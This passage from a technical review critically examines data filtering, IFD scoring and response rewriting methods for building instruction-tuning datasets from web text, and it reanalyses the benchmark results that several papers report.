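The filter runs in two rounds. In the first, a model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 seed pairs rates all the candidates. Li and colleagues then fine-tune the base model on the seed pairs plus the best-rated candidates, and the improved model rates all the candidates again. In this second round, 195,043 pairs scored at least 4 and 41,821 scored at least 4.5. The final model trains on the smaller set. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which builds on this procedure, describes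 the final set as the pairs that scored 5.

To measure the raters' accuracy, one of Humpback's authors labelled 250 pairs and judged 20% of them high quality. In the table below, precision is the share of a rater's selected pairs that the author also judged high quality, and recall is the share of the author's high-quality pairs that the rater selected. The last column gives the win rate against text-davinci-003, with its standard error, for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 100 of the selected pairs.

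| Rater | Precision | Recall | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.7 ± 3.0 |
| Second-round model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.7 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.0 ± 3.1 |

There were about 50 high-quality pairs. The first-round model selected about ten pairs, of which four or five were high quality. The second-round model selected about 42, of which 22 were high quality. Random selection would have a precision of 0.2, so both models did much better than chance, but about half the pairs they selected were not high quality.

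If the same precision held for the full pool, about 20,000 of the 41,821 pairs Humpback selected would not be high quality. This estimate is uncertain because the labelled pairs may not be typical of the pool. The second-round model selected about 17% of the labelled pairs but only 8% of the pool.

Li and colleagues conclude that better raters select better training data. The precision and recall figures clearly show that the raters improved, but the win rates are too noisy to show that the trained models did. The two rounds' win rates differ by only 2 points, and even GPT-4's lead of 5.3 points over the first round is little more than one standard error of the difference. GPT-4's accuracy suggests that much of the filter's weakness came from the small seed-trained raters. A developer could now use a capable and fairly cheap model instead, but would give up the independence from stronger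 models that Li and colleagues wanted.

Li and colleagues' tests with larger datasets give stronger evidence for filtering. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of either unfiltered pairs, pairs that scored at least 4, or pairs that scored at least 4.5. Adding unfiltered pairs didn't improve the win rate, and could lower it when there was no seed data. Adding high-scoring pairs kept improving the win rate, and the gains had not levelled off at 40,000 pairs. The selected web pairs alone did no better than seed pairs alone, but combining the two gave large gains. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from a similar rating filter, perhaps because their reverse model produced fewer bad instructions.

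Humpback also limits the harm from web text in a simpler way, by labelling it. Li and colleagues add the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to each seed pair and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to each web pair, so that the model can learn the two styles separately. With both sentences in the prompt at test time, the win rate was 66.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and tested without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

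### Distance between embeddings

Comparing texts by embedding distance still requires regenerating the text, but the words don't have to match. In the optional pruning step of Cycle-Instruct, Shen and colleagues group the pairs into 200 clusters and drop the 5% of each cluster with the largest distances between the original and regenerated texts. This preserves variety, but it removes the same share of a cluster of cookie notices as of a cluster of excellent explanations. The rule therefore suits collections that are already fairly clean, like most of those in the paper, and could do little for a raw web crawl.

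The description also leaves some doubt about which pairs the rule removes. The paper's formula drops the pairs with the largest distances, but the text calls the method "k-center greedy". That name normally refers to repeatedly picking the item farthest from those already picked, to cover the whole collection, which would tend to keep unusual items.

Shen and colleagues write that pruning brought improvements "across every benchmark". Their average scores don't quite bear this out:

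| Collection | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 53.24 | 54.17 | +0.93 |
| Dolly | 51.07 | 51.00 | −0.07 |
| Medical flashcards | 63.0 | 63.6 | +0.6 |
| Open Assistant | 51.72 | 51.98 | +0.26 |
| WikiHow | 50.62 | 51.07 | +0.45 |

Eighteen of the 24 scores behind these averages rose, five fell and one stayed the same. The largest falls were from 76% to 73% on medical genetics and from 57.8% to 56.6% on college medicine, both after training on the medical text.

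Eighteen scores rose and five fell, but this is weaker evidence of a small benefit than it would be if the scores were independent. They come from only five pairs of models, and several scores from one model can move together by chance. Shen and colleagues also report that the pruned versions did better on AlpacaEval, which fits with a small benefit. They don't compare the pruning with removing a random 5% of the data, which would show how much scores vary when the training data changes slightly.

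### A model that compares the original and regenerated texts

A language model can also read both texts and decide whether they agree. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a check to build training data for the humanities and social sciences, where two good answers may share little wording. Embeddings may work poorly on this kind of material. In the paper's plot of embeddings, original documents and regenerated answers formed separate clusters, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.20. The distance between such texts could partly reflect whether a person or a model wrote them.

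They started with about 30 million documents from books, academic papers, Wikipedia and web crawls, and used one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for every later step. The model identified 2.09 million documents in 14 fields, from history to sports. It then rated them on twelve aspects of quality, and filtering by these ratings left 1.07 million. The model removed web clutter from these documents and polished the writing before generating instructions.

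Each instruction has to specify the document's field, genre, length, main points, structure and narrative voice, and can't refer to a source document. The model also writes a persona describing the stance, mindset and tone the writer should adopt. These attributes make the instructions long, at 253 tokens on average.

For the check, the model answers the instruction without seeing the document. A judge then sees the instruction, the original document and the regenerated answer, and gives a reason and a verdict of 1 or 0. As the paper describes it, a pair passes only if the document and the answer agree in their core content and the instruction covers the essential information without mentioning the document. The judging prompt is less strict, because it has the judge decide mainly on the instruction and use the agreement between the texts as "a supplementary reference".

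For each pair that passes, the model writes another answer, this time with the original document in its prompt. The model may borrow facts, examples and style from the document, but it must follow the instruction wherever the two conflict. Peng and colleagues call this "teacher-forced answering", although the model writes freely. Unlike forced scoring, the method doesn't measure the probability of the original text. The new answer replaces the document as the response in the final dataset, which has 237,340 pairs. The whole procedure took 2,400 GPU-hours.

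Peng and colleagues tested the parts of the method by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base. The table lists scores for the untuned model, for training on instructions with attributes, for adding the check, and for also adding the new answers.

| Capability | Untuned | Attributes | With check | With check and new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 31.95 | 56.71 | 58.86 | 60.01 |
| Emotional perception | 25.10 | 46.02 | 51.28 | 51.31 |
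| Social interaction | 61.91 | 58.97 | 65.86 | 67.67 |
| Instruction following | 31.18 | 38.67 | 38.67 | 47.70 |
| World knowledge | 77.07 | 77.17 | 77.24 | 76.81 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 76.89 | 78.37 | 77.77 | 77.86 |
| Long context | 46.24 | 28.37 | 47.24 | 48.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 32.76 | 25.83 | 24.86 | 32.62 |
| Average | 47.89 | 51.26 | 55.22 | 57.84 |

The paper reports an average of 50.73 for the untuned model, but the mean of that model's eight scores is 47.89. The other three averages are correct.

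The average of eight scores is 3.96 points higher with the check, a large gain for a filter, but about 60% of that gain (2.36 points) comes from the long-context score, which rises by 18.87 points. The average of the other seven rises by only 1.8 points. Much of the long-context gain also reverses a loss, since training without the check had left that score almost 18 points below the untuned model's.

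The recovery may have little to do with handling long texts. The score is the average of two benchmarks, CoQA and GovReport. CoQA tests question answering about a passage, and replies are scored by their word overlap with a reference answer, which is usually short. GovReport tests summarization of government reports. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a related paper, reports the two scores separately for a range of models, and all the GovReport scores are between 21 and 22.2. If GovReport was equally stable in HSS-Synth, the CoQA score must have been about 35 without the check and about 73 with it. A model that replies to a short question with an essay would score badly on CoQA even if it understood the passage.

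The check on instructions didn't change the score for instruction following. The score rose by 9 points only when Peng and colleagues added the new answers. That rise and a 7.8-point rise in reading comprehension account for about 80% of what the new answers added to the average.

The check may also not be the only difference between the second and third columns. The third column's model was trained on regenerated answers, but the paper doesn't specify whether the second column's model was trained on regenerated answers or the original documents. If it was trained on the documents, the 3.96 points include the effect of replacing human text with model text.

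If they were regenerated answers, another comparison has the same problem. Peng and colleagues also applied LongForm's plainer backtranslation to the same documents with the same model. It averaged 37.57, well below the untuned model, and they credit the attributes for the improvement to 51.26. LongForm normally uses the documents themselves as responses, so part of the improvement could come from the change in responses instead.

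Another result makes it hard to believe that filtering alone had a large effect. When GPT-4.1 ran the same kind of check on a sample of 1,000 polished documents, it passed 95.9% of the generated instructions. At a similar pass rate, the check in the full procedure would have removed only about one pair in 25. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which ran that check, may have been stricter, but the paper doesn't report its rejection rate.

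A published example suggests that the test could be lenient. The original text promotes Heart IQ, a self-help programme that it describes as four mutually supporting skills. The instruction asks for an essay of about 413 tokens on the four skills and lists most of the text's other points. The regenerated answer gives the skills as opening the heart, tracking desires, inspired action and heart-centred communication. The new answer, written with access to the document, gives them as emotional connection, embodiment, love and authenticity. The two answers disagree about the main fact in the text, and Peng and colleagues treat the second list as correct. The pair must still have passed the test, because it went on to the final step.

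The original never plainly lists the four skills, so a better instruction might not have prevented the disagreement. But a check for strict agreement in core content should have rejected the pair. The example also shows that the check encourages instructions that list the document's points, structure and exact length. These are easier to satisfy faithfully than a natural question, but few users would write them.

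BridgeAlign uses the same check to build data for preference training, in which a model sees two responses to an instruction and learns to favour one. The two responses are the original document and the regenerated one. Always favouring the human document lowered the average score of an already instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B from 60.70 to 60.40. Favouring whichever text a model rated higher raised it to 61.93. The best version, at 63.05, had a model make a slightly worse copy of the higher-rated text and trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the higher-rated text to the copy. All these versions use the check, so these scores don't measure how much it contributes.

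The ratings are a reason to be cautious about the judge. The regenerated text scored higher than the original in 77.6% of cases and lower in 15.7%. Peng, Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the web text and partly to "model affinity", because the same model wrote the regenerated texts and rated them. That model is also the judge in the check, and a similar bias could make it too generous to its own instructions and answers. Both papers find good agreement between the quality ratings and human judgements, but this doesn't test the verdicts on whether two texts match.

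BridgeAlign's own example raises a more basic problem. The original reviews a recital by the pianist Nicolas Hodges. The instruction asks for an essay on "a pianist's interpretation" of a Lachenmann sonata and two named works by Schumann, without naming Hodges or the Lachenmann piece, *Serynade*. The regenerated document names both, and it repeats the reviewer's description of fingers "caressing" the quiet notes and his complaint about too much pedal, which are also missing from the instruction. A model is very unlikely to have produced all this without the review in its prompt. If the check compared texts produced this way, they would agree no matter how poor the instruction was.

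## Whether to keep easy pairs or hard ones

The mutual filter keeps a pair when the forward model can easily predict the response from the instruction. Another popular method for selecting instruction data seems to do the opposite. It measures how much the instruction lowers the cross-entropy of the response and keeps the pairs with the smallest positive reductions.

### What IFD measures

This measure is called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, a different group from the one behind Humpback, introduced it to pick examples from large synthetic datasets. With L for the mean cross-entropy per token, they define it as

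IFD = L(y|x) / L(y)

IFD is the cross-entropy of the response given the instruction, divided by its cross-entropy without the instruction. An IFD of 0.5 means that the instruction halves the cross-entropy. Above 1, the instruction makes the response harder to predict. The method treats this as a sign that the two don't belong together, so it discards those pairs and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. The reasoning is that a model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining, so it has little to learn from a pair if the instruction already makes the response easy to predict.

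Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, divide perplexities instead of losses, and both versions are still in use. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the ratio becomes

IFD = exp(L(y|x) − L(y))

Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log IFD = L(y) − L(y|x) = (1/n) × log [p(y|x) / p(y)]

where n is the number of tokens in the response. The logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y) is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the instruction reveals about this particular response. With perplexities, −log IFD is therefore the average information per token that the instruction gives about the response. A high IFD means that the instruction gives little. The task may be difficult, but the instruction may also be vague or irrelevant, or the response may be predictable without it.

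In the version with losses, 1 − IFD is the proportion of the cross-entropy that the instruction removes, rather than the amount. Both versions equal 1 for the same pairs, but they can rank other pairs differently. For the three invented pairs used earlier, the table also lists the cross-entropies without the instruction.

| Pair | Tokens | L(y\|x) | L(y) | IFD, perplexities | IFD, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
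| A, recipe | 50 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B, article | 400 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| C, cookie notice | 40 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

IFD shows the problem with the cookie notice, which cross-entropy alone does not. The instruction adds almost nothing, since it lowers the notice's perplexity by only 5%. But a rule that favors high IFD would still keep the notice, because 0.95 is below 1. It would rank C first, then B, then A, the same order as mean cross-entropy gives. The "easy" and "hard" rules therefore select the same pairs here, starting with the worst one. They conflict directly only when two responses are about equally predictable without an instruction. Favoring low IFD is the exact opposite of favoring high IFD, and would put the recipe first and the notice last.

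### A preference for long responses

Bayes' rule limits how much an instruction can reveal:

p(y|x) / p(y) = p(x|y) / p(x)

The total information can't exceed −log p(x), the instruction's cross-entropy summed over its tokens, because p(x|y) can't exceed 1. A 15-token instruction at 4 nats per token can supply at most 60 nats, which is just enough for the recipe (50 × 1.2 = 60). The article's invented figures come to 400 × 0.9 = 360 nats, so its instruction would have to be very detailed. With only 60 nats, the article's cross-entropy would fall by just 0.15 nats per token, for an IFD of 0.86. A language model's probabilities don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the limit should hold roughly.

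A preference for high IFD is therefore partly a preference for long responses to short instructions. The pairs that Li, Zhang and colleagues selected from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, fit this pattern. The most common requests were to write or generate a story among the 5% of pairs with the highest IFD, and to rewrite or edit a sentence among the 5% with the lowest. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that a request to edit a sentence contains most of the words in the response, while a request for a story contains very few.

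Averaging over tokens can also be misleading. *T-SHIRT* (2025) likewise prefers high IFD and discards scores of 1 or more, but it shows a pair whose high IFD becomes low when calculated only on selected tokens.

### The reverse score

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, add a score for the other direction:

r-IFD = exp(L(x|y′) − L(x))

Here y′ is the response placed in a prompt that asks for the instruction. A low value means the response makes the instruction much easier to predict. They prefer low values and took the idea from Humpback.

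By Bayes' rule, both scores come from the same total information. IFD averages it over the response's tokens, and r-IFD averages it over the instruction's. Preferring a high IFD and a low r-IFD therefore favours short instructions that are obvious from the response but don't specify most of its content, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

Their method starts from existing pairs, which a stronger model such as ChatGPT rewrites in two steps. After the instruction is revised, the model that will later be trained keeps whichever version of the pair has the higher IFD. After the response is revised, it keeps the version with the lower r-IFD. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model with others that used different selection rules, on 218 prompts:

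| Rule for accepting a rewrite | Full method wins | Ties | Full method loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD only | 58 | 107 | 53 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 99 | 55 |
| r-IFD only | 74 | 96 | 48 |
| Random choice | 81 | 94 | 43 |

Most of the gain seems to come from IFD, since adding r-IFD produced only five more wins than losses. But a perplexity rule did almost as well. Under that rule, Li and colleagues accepted a rewrite if its perplexity "improved", which presumably means it fell. If so, a rule that favours easy responses roughly matched one that favours high IFD.

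The reverse score would probably add little to instruction backtranslation. The reverse model generates each instruction from the response, so the instruction will nearly always be predictable under that model. The score might still identify generic instructions, which are fairly predictable even without the response.

### Tests on data that was already matched

In 2023, Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B for one epoch on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters, so that it could follow simple instructions. They then used it to score the 52,002 pairs in Alpaca, whose responses came from text-davinci-003. A model trained on the 5% of pairs with the highest IFD had an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.7%, compared with 26.5% for the original Alpaca model, trained on all the pairs. Human judges preferred the answers of the model trained on the 5% on 49 of 100 prompts and those of the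 original model on 26.

The results were weaker on WizardLM, a collection of 70,000 more complex pairs. The model trained on the top 10% won 37 human comparisons and lost 31, which could easily be chance. Its AlpacaEval win rate was about the same as with all the data. In both cases MMLU scores fell by about five points.

The comparisons with other selection rules on Alpaca are more informative. Random subsets did worse than the full dataset, and the pairs with the lowest IFD did worst of all. Choosing the pairs whose responses had the highest cross-entropy given the instruction also did badly, so a hard response isn't enough by itself to make a pair worth keeping. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test choosing the pairs with the lowest cross-entropy, which is the mutual filter's rule.

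*Superfiltering* made this selection about 20 times faster by computing IFD with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. On three datasets, the rank correlation between GPT-2's scores and those of Llama-2-7B was 0.68 to 0.80, where 1 means the same order. The 5% of pairs that each model scored highest overlapped by only 24% to 42%, yet on Alpaca, training on either selection produced better models than training on the full dataset. The exact pairs chosen may therefore matter less than what kind of pairs they are.

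Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, compared whole datasets instead of pairs. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on each set of answers. A dataset's average IFD, computed with the base model, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the trained model's performance, compared with 0.43 for perplexity. The best predictor, at 0.89, was a quality rating reduced by a penalty for responses with a high L(y). The penalty, which favors responses that are already likely under the base model, helped only slightly, since the rating alone reached 0.87.

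*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, April 2026) tested IFD on newer models. Han and Huang trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each model with one trained on the full dataset. The score is 1 + (wins − losses) / (number of prompts), so a score above 1 means the model trained on 10% won more often than it lost. IFD selection scored between 1.19 and 1.29 in the four comparisons. Han and Huang's own method scored higher in three of them, by at most 0.017.

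These results show that IFD is still competitive, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from IFD. All five selection methods beat the full dataset, and the comparison doesn't include a random 10% subset, so some of the gain may come from training on less data.

Han and Huang's method also puts a pair in the prompt as a worked example and measures how much it lowers the IFD of related pairs. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top 10% by this measure and the top 10% by IFD shared 10.1% of their pairs, about what chance would produce. On WizardLM, the overlap was 14.4%. The rank correlations over the full lists were positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract describes the relationship as negative. A hard pair is therefore not reliably a helpful example for other tasks.

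### Cleaning first, then choosing hard pairs

*Quality over Quantity* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tests a separate check for correctness combined with a preference for high IFD. It selects training data for writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The method, VeriSelector, starts with 27,532 pairs and removes those whose code fails a simulation. It then drops pairs with an IFD of 1 or more, sorts the rest into 100 clusters and keeps the pairs with the highest IFD from each, with the number kept proportional to the cluster's size.

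The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over three benchmarks. The selected sets contain 20% of the data for Qwen2.5-Coder and 25% for the other two models.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | CodeLlama 7B | SeedCoder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 37.2 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| Random pairs | 40.8 | 33.5 | 45.5 |
| Highest IFD, no simulation | 43.5 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
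| Random pairs that pass simulation | 41.6 | 34.6 | 46.3 |
| VeriSelector | 44.1 | 38.7 | 48.9 |

Random pairs beat the full dataset on all three models, by nearly eight points on SeedCoder, so a selection rule can beat the full dataset without being better than random selection. IFD alone beat random pairs by 2.7 and 2.4 points on two models and trailed them by 1.1 on the third. VeriSelector beat random pairs from the simulated pool by 2.5 to 4.1 points, but part of that gain may come from the clustering, since no ablation replaces the IFD ranking with a random choice within each cluster. The benchmarks have only 56, 50 and 156 problems, so a few problems can make a difference of two or three points.

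### High IFD in a very large pool

A second paper from September 2026 comes closer to the conditions of web data. Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, started with about 17.85 million translation examples from ten public collections. They computed IFD from losses without first checking the translations, then dropped examples that scored 1 or more and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the rest. This left 1.75 million examples, which implies that the cutoff at 1 removed only about 2% of the pool.

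Chay-intr and colleagues compared their final four-billion-parameter model, which used IFD selection, with one trained on random examples from the pool. After a correction for length, a judge preferred the model with IFD selection 58.2% of the time on plain translation and 50.7% of the time when the prompts also set rules for wording or format. The standard errors were between 2.1 and 2.5 points. On two outside translation benchmarks, the models' average scores differed by about 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that IFD selection matched the model to their own test set, which came from the same pool, but did not improve its translations in general.

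Selecting for high IFD should be risky in such a pool, because a source sentence that barely helps to predict its translation probably doesn't match it. But before training, a larger model replaced the original translations of the selected sentences with new ones, so a mismatched translation could do little damage. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same rule would be safe when the original text stays in the pair, as it does in MAIN.

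### Whether the two rules suit different pools

Both rules could be right, but for different data. In a noisy pool, many responses don't answer their instructions, and favouring predictable responses removes them. In a clean pool, nearly every response answers its instruction, so a high IFD is more likely to indicate an open-ended request that the model can learn from.

This fits most of the evidence. In Alpaca and WizardLM, models wrote the responses to answer the given instructions, so few pairs should be badly mismatched, and selecting pairs with high IFD worked well. In the noisy web crawl that Junczys-Dowmunt filtered, selecting pairs by a score that favoured low cross-entropy beat random selection by seven BLEU points.

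But a result from *Selective Reflection-Tuning* complicates the claim about clean pools. After rewriting had improved the WizardLM data, training on the 2% of pairs with the highest IFD gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 74.3%. The rate rose to 78.4% with the top 10%, 82.5% with the top 30% and 83.2% with all the data. Discarding the easier pairs therefore no longer helped, though high-IFD pairs may still have been better than random ones. Li and colleagues don't report results for random subsets of these sizes.

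Backtranslated data doesn't fit either description well. Complete mismatches should be uncommon, but vague instructions and boilerplate are not, and both tend to have an IFD just below 1. Even the request to summarize events in suburban areas makes the words of an article about suburban burglaries a little more likely, so the pair would probably pass the cutoff. A rule that prefers high IFD would then keep many of the pairs a developer most wants to remove.

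Keeping only the pairs with the lowest IFD scores would favour unnatural instructions that list the passage's contents, because an instruction scores low when it reveals much of the response.

A middle range avoids both extremes. *Technical Report* (2024), which describes an entry to the BetterMixture data-selection competition, keeps pairs with an IFD between 0.2 and 0.9. With either formula, this range would keep the recipe and the article and reject the cookie notice. But if the instruction were worth 60 nats, the range would only just keep the article, so fixed limits would work best among responses of similar length.

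None of these studies tests IFD selection on backtranslated web text. Yang and colleagues don't compare it with the mutual filter, and none of the earlier methods in their main comparison uses it. For a raw pool like MAIN's, removing the pairs with the highest IFD seems a better first step than selecting them, but this is an inference from other kinds of data.

A direct test would take little compute. If the mutual filter uses forced scoring, it already computes L(y|x), and IFD needs only one more pass over the responses without their instructions. That pass takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly six hours on one A100, under the same assumptions as the earlier compute estimates. The developer could then train on each of five sets of pairs, equal in size and matched for response length: low cross-entropy, low IFD, middling IFD, high IFD and random.

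## Rewriting the web response

A filter can remove bad pairs, but it doesn't change the text of the pairs it keeps. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blog page about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. The reverse model's instruction is a question about when the orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe and whether it made recordings there. The page has a full answer: Georg Solti led the tour in November 1990, and it produced two recordings. But the page opens with a notice that the reader is browsing posts tagged "András Schiff", followed by congratulations to another conductor, Bernard Haitink, on an award. A model trained on this pair would learn to put unrelated text before its answers. The rating model gave the pair 1 out of 5, so the filter would discard the answer along with the unrelated text.

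*DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why an accurate document can be a poor response. First, parts of it may be useless to the person asking, and simple rules can't always remove them. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about research into aliens includes sentences that only build suspense but are close enough to the topic to survive preprocessing. Second, people write web pages for many purposes, so the text may be full of personal opinion where an assistant should be neutral.

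Several methods therefore add a rewriter, a model that turns the web text into a cleaner response. The response is then no longer human-written, so these methods lose a main attraction of backtranslation.

### Back-and-forth translation

Nguyen and colleagues build their data in four steps:

1. They take documents from the Common Crawl part of Dolma, a free web corpus whose makers have already removed HTML and duplicates.
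2. A reverse model, Llama-2-70B trained on 3,200 Open Assistant pairs, writes an instruction for each document.
3. A forward model trained on the same pairs rates each candidate pair on Humpback's five-point scale. Only pairs that score 5 go on, which is 13.6% of the pool.
4. Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, receives the instruction and the web text, and rewrites the text as a response.

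The prompt in step 4 presents the web text as a draft. It instructs the model to copy from the draft where possible, answer the question directly and leave out anything extraneous. It also says, "Try not to add new facts that are not already in the draft response." But it includes instructions to show expert knowledge and write an engaging, insightful answer, which encourages the model to add facts when the draft is thin. Rewriting shortened the average response from 499 tokens to 468.

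One aim was to avoid ClueWeb, which costs money and needs hand-written rules for parsing pages. The choice of corpus seems to matter little. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 filtered but unrewritten pairs had a win rate of 68.04% with text from ClueWeb, 67.92% with Dolma and 66.83% with C4. These differences are well within the noise.

The main comparison used 12,800 pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 51,200 for a 70-billion-parameter one, plus the seed pairs in both cases. The first two results columns are win rates against text-davinci-003. The last two come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge. The final column also corrects for length, because judging models tend to prefer longer answers.

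| Web pairs | 7B | 70B | 70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 70B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | 71.70 | 87.42 | 11.90 | 16.71 |
| Rewritten only | 73.44 | 90.52 | 12.66 | 17.44 |
| Filtered and rewritten | 74.38 | 91.74 | 12.07 | 16.68 |

The smaller model's win rates have standard errors of about 1.6 points, so even the 2.7-point gap between the first and last rows could be chance. The 70B results are stronger. Adding rewriting to filtering raised the win rate by 4.3 points, nearly three standard errors of the difference, while adding filtering to rewriting raised it by only 1.2 points, less than one standard error. Filtering also requires far more data, since a developer who keeps only pairs scored 5 needs about 376,000 candidates to end up with 51,200.

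On AlpacaEval 2 the three versions are within a point of each other. Nguyen and colleagues give these results less weight because the scores are close and because length control may favour models trained on GPT outputs. Both points are reasonable, but using text-davinci-003 as the reference is also a problem, because a model that already beats it nine times out of ten has little room to improve. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the length-controlled scores were 17.66 with filtering only, 21.54 with rewriting only and 19.09 with both. Rewriting again scored highest, but without the filter. The evidence for rewriting is therefore fairly good, but it is weak for filtering by rating first.

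Rewriting also seems to improve how the answers read more than what the model knows. At 70B, adding rewriting to the filtered data slightly lowered all four multiple-choice scores the paper reports, including MMLU, which fell from 62.8 to 61.4.

### Rewriting compared with distillation

Llama-2-70B-chat could in principle ignore the draft and answer from memory. The result would be ordinary synthetic data, and the web text would only have suggested the instruction. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues had the same model answer the same instructions without the web text, which they call distilling.

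They first compared the texts using MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are. It embeds every text with a small language model, GPT-2 by default, sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares how the two collections are spread across the clusters. A score near 1 means the collections are almost indistinguishable. Two separate sets of 10,000 distilled answers scored 0.960 against each other. The original web texts scored 0.034 against the distilled answers, and the rewritten texts scored 0.340.

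The rewritten texts are clearly not just distilled answers. Nguyen and colleagues also describe them as lying between the web text and the distilled answers, but supporting that would require a score comparing the rewritten text with the web text, which the paper doesn't report. MAUVE is also sensitive to both style and content, so it can't show whether the facts in a rewritten response came from the page.

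The second test compared rewritten and distilled responses by training the 70B model on 25,600 instructions with each. The win rate was 90.22% with rewriting and 87.58% with distillation. The difference of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 1.6, so the evidence that rewriting is better is suggestive but not conclusive. On AlpacaEval 2, rewriting scored 13.05 and distillation 11.95, but with length control the scores were nearly equal, at 17.90 and 17.80.

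The orchestra example shows more clearly what the page can add. Without the page, Llama-2-70B-chat dated the tour to 1971 and listed recordings of Tchaikovsky and Shostakovich. With the page, the model gave the page's date and both of its recordings, of Bruckner and Mahler. It also kept the congratulations to Haitink but moved them to the end. In another example, someone asks why nobody rides the train in San Jose. The distilled answer lists eight reasons that would apply to almost any city, while the rewritten one gives local figures for ridership and subsidies.

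The same kind of difference appears across whole datasets. An automatic tagger counted an average of 8.3 distinct topics and intentions per text in the filtered Dolma documents, 6.6 after rewriting, and 5.2 in the chatbot answers of ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. Rewriting removes some of the web text's variety, but the result is still more varied than model-written data usually is.

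The instructions were less impressive. When Llama-2-70B-chat wrote all the responses, training on the backtranslated instructions produced a better model than training on either of two purely synthetic sets, but a worse one than training on real users' prompts from ShareGPT, even when the prompts were of similar length.

*Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test of what the page adds. The model first answers the instruction without the page and then revises its answer with the page in view, so skipping the revision amounts to distillation. Skipping it lowered a Llama-3-8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.17 to 31.61 and its MMLU score from 61.15 to 59.83, but raised its strict IFEval prompt score from 43.55 to 44.73. Each result is an average over five training runs, which makes small differences more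 credible. Only a third of the data consists of revised answers. In the rest, the instruction includes the web text and a request to rewrite it, so the effect might be larger on a dataset made entirely of revised answers.

### Dog Instruct and REInstruct

Dog Instruct uses one model, called a wrapper, to write the instruction and the response together. The wrapper is a Llama-2 model that Chen, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 3,300 examples, each with a document as the input and an instruction-response pair as the output. GPT-4 produced these examples. For about 300, it wrote a pair for a real document after seeing some hand-made examples. For about 3,000, it merged the instruction and response from an Alpaca pair into a made-up document. This second set is itself a small backtranslation, and it gives the wrapper a much wider range of instructions to imitate. Without this set, the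 final win rate fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The wrapper then processed 20,000 documents of 500 to 1,000 tokens. To catch invented content, Chen, Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of the instruction's tokens that also occur in the document, and did the same for the response. They dropped a pair if either share was below a threshold. This left 12,426 pairs. About three quarters of the final set came from Wikipedia and WikiHow. Without the overlap check, the win rate was 32.0%.

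In an ablation, plain backtranslation on the same documents had a win rate of only 5.9%. The result supports rewriting, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. A model trained on an unofficial copy of Humpback's data, also unrewritten, reached 41.0% in the same paper, so the 5.9% may reflect how poorly these documents suit direct use as much as the benefit of rewriting. The model trained on Dog Instruct also wrote much longer answers than the one trained on the Humpback copy, averaging 1,149 tokens against 755, and the benchmark did not correct for length. Jiang and colleagues also found that Dog Instruct outperformed plain backtranslation when both used the same web documents.

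In a manual check of 50 pairs from each dataset, the response followed the instruction in 96% of Dog Instruct's pairs and 48% of the Humpback copy's. Each dataset had factual errors in 12% of the pairs checked. The rewriting therefore made responses more relevant without an obvious loss of accuracy, although six errors in 50 pairs is consistent with a true error rate of about 6% to 24%.

REInstruct keeps the reverse model's instruction unchanged and rewrites only the response. Chen, Guan and colleagues treat the rewriting as reading comprehension, with the web text as the passage and the instruction as the question. They had ChatGPT answer 4,000 such questions and trained a Llama-7B model on the answers.

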